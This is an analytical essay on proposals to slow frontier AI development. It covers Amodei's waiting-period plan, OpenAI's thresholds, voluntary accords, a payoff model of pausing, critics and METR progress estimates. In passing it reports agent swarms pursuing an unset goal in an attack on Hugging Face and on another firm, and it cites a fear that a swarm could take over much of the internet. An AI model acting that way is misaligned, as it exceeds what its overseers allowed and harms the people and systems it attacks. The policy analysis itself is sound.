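Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already accepted the pace argument in June. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress may need to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses" in a data centre. He also cited the Collingridge dilemma and Hayek's point about what regulators cannot know. But he concluded that governments should start with transparency and move to binding rules once the risks are clear. He thought the risks were now clear, and proposed tests like those for aircraft, with a government power to block unsafe models.

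By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm of agents had pursued a goal nobody had set them in the Hugging Face attack (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, but that current models could, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

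Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Others in the industry had been moving in the same direction. Amodei links his title phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) reported on 6 September that OpenAI's chief scientist thought no company should keep scaling at maximum speed.

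In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for an American law. Its most original element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research.

A waiting period delays a company's research only slightly while AI helps little, and delays it most when models are improving one another fastest, which is when Amodei wants a slowdown. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the last. A company that waits 14 days to use it loses 1.4 days of work at the old pace. If the new model doubles their speed, the company loses 14 days of work from the same wait. The rule also requires no forecast. A regulator would still have to decide what counts as a significantly better model, and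 a company could try to release its improvements in steps too small to count.

OpenAI prefers thresholds, and its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies should have to prove their safeguards before passing each successive level of ability. It suggests measuring ability mainly by perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so better models score lower. A shared measure would let companies compare themselves, and OpenAI has published its own scores over time. But companies would have to use the same secret test texts, because a model trained on a text predicts it too well. Perplexity can also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

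Another proposal is a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerage firms must join to deal with the public. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a government agency. An AI equivalent could hire people who understand the models and revise its rules faster than Congress can. The law would probably have to make membership compulsory, because the company most willing to take risks would have the least reason to join.

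The agreements that governments have reached are much weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not oblige anyone to slow down. Four days earlier, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, but these do not oblige anyone to slow down either.

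### Why one company hesitates to pause

Each company's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause. Each pause is worth 2 to each company, because it reduces a danger that threatens both. A company that pauses alone also loses 3 in business to its rival. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The table shows what the company choosing a row earns.

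| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | −1 |
| Continue | 5 | 0 |

Each company earns 1 more by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and earn nothing, although each would earn 4 if both paused. Anthropic's February policy follows the same logic, because stopping helps a company's rivals most when the company has no lead.

Verification changes the result because it makes a conditional promise possible. Suppose both companies agree to pause, and each will resume as soon as it catches the other cheating. If the probability of catching a company before it gains anything from cheating is q, cheating earns 5(1 − q) on average. Keeping the agreement earns 4, which is more than cheating earns once q is above 20%, so inspectors who miss most violations could be good enough. But if a company could take 10 from a paused rival instead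 of 3, cheating would earn 12(1 − q), and inspectors would have to catch more than two-thirds of violations. A voluntary agreement therefore needs better inspection as AI becomes more profitable.

OpenAI describes the same problem. It writes that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It is not clear that its rivals waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin reports that, a day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, attributed Gemini's progress to self-improvement.

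Even so, companies paused alone, which they should never do according to the table. The table leaves out what a company risks by continuing. A developer whose agents have just attacked another firm faces lawsuits, investigations and wary customers if it happens again. If pausing spares it losses of more than 1, it will pause whatever its rival does. This fits OpenAI's behaviour, since it stopped after accidents and resumed within weeks once it had improved its safeguards. It also suggests that self-interest will lead companies to pause briefly after visible accidents but do much less about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

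Anthropic's November delay fits that explanation less well. Its leaders may have put safety ahead of profit, but the delay may also have cost less than it seems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. One morning's prices are weak evidence, particularly for a company listed less than two weeks earlier, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

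Inspection is difficult because the evidence that would reassure rivals is also what they would most like to copy. Anthropic's redactions in METR's November study are an example. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defends the redactions but accepts that they make METR's work harder for others to check. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee. Inspectors could be bound to secrecy, as bank supervisors are, and publish only whether a company kept its promise. This would solve part of the problem, but everyone else would have to trust the inspectors.

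### Opponents on both sides

Trump has rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in September that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Each government gives the other a reason to keep going. Trump's words don't quite match his administration's actions, since the Commerce Department had already suspended access to models in June.

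Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If every developer bore all the harm its models caused, separate decisions like this might be enough. But a developer that bears only part of the harm will delay too rarely and too briefly.

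Others suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that regulation only companies with many lawyers can follow would let today's leaders write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei's plan offers many ways to control AI but none to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Alberto mentions a more cynical reading, that the September essay was marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

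The first charge is partly right. A joint slowdown preserves the current ranking, which benefits the leading company most, and Amodei writes that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But the effect on smaller companies depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would barely affect a small company and might help it catch up. A costly licence for every developer would have the effect Le Pogam fears. Anthropic has also adopted a short waiting period before any law requires one, which a company interested only in burdening others would not do.

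The opposite objection is that the proposals are far too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that making AI safe requires many years of slowdown. Amodei puts the lead of American companies over Chinese ones at 6 to 12 months, so if the American companies all stopped completely for six weeks, they would use up an eighth to a quarter of it. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. He takes the rivals' behaviour as given, whereas Lifland treats it as negotiable. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet offered the other a limit, so neither view has been tested.

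### The trend after a few weeks' delay

None of the pauses was long enough to be visible in the data. If time horizons double every four months, a company that did nothing for two weeks would end up with a horizon about 8% shorter than otherwise, and a six-week standstill would make it 21% shorter. A standstill would have to last more than three and a half months to bring METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 down to the lower end of its confidence interval. Averaging over many models would make smaller changes detectable, but few models have appeared since August.

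The real pauses stopped only part of the work. Lifland's group estimates with its own model of AI progress that postponing pretraining by six weeks, while research continues, delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. By the same model, a 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures depend on a contested model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. But it is plausible that a waiting period causes a longer delay, because it applies to every new model, while a pretraining delay happens once.

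Measured progress at Anthropic did not slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, when it also paused some of its riskier training. METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers those months. The pauses may still have had an effect, since progress might have been faster without them, and the estimate is too imprecise to detect a delay of weeks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow.

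Pausing releases will make the trend harder to read. Public charts plot each model on the day it comes out, so if Anthropic holds a model back for two months, progress will appear slower even if nothing has changed inside the company. thezvi points out that the recent acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Outsiders could therefore think a company has slowed development when it is only withholding models. It is also too early to know whether the extra weeks made any model safer, because that would require comparing models trained with and without the delay, and the first model trained after it does not yet exist.

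### Four effects, and a reason to try

AI development continued throughout 2026. The Commerce Department temporarily stopped access to some of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI stopped one release, which may turn out to be only a delay. Most other measures were delays of a few days or weeks. Anthropic moved more than 100 skilled people from making models more capable to making them safer, which is differential technological development within one company. Conditions on how models are trained and used may last longest. Companies can continue to train models without live internet access and wait before using new ones for research after a pause ends, but they can also drop rules they impose on themselves, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

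The government itself has contributed mainly one order and a voluntary accord. The evidence counts against the strong claim that organisations cannot slow a technology, but it does not show that they can do so for long while competitors keep going. Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, thinks governments should try to regulate AI even though they will probably fail.

It can be consistent to expect regulation to fail and still support trying it. Suppose a regulation has a 20% chance of success, and that success gains 10 while failure loses 1. Trying is then worth 2 − 0.8, or 1.2 on average. Taleb's cook has the same kind of payoff, with small losses and occasional large gains, but regulation has it only as long as failures do little harm. If a failed law loses 3, because it entrenches the largest companies or persuades the public that someone is in control, the average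 falls to −0.4. People who expect regulation to fail therefore have the most reason to choose rules that a later government can easily undo.
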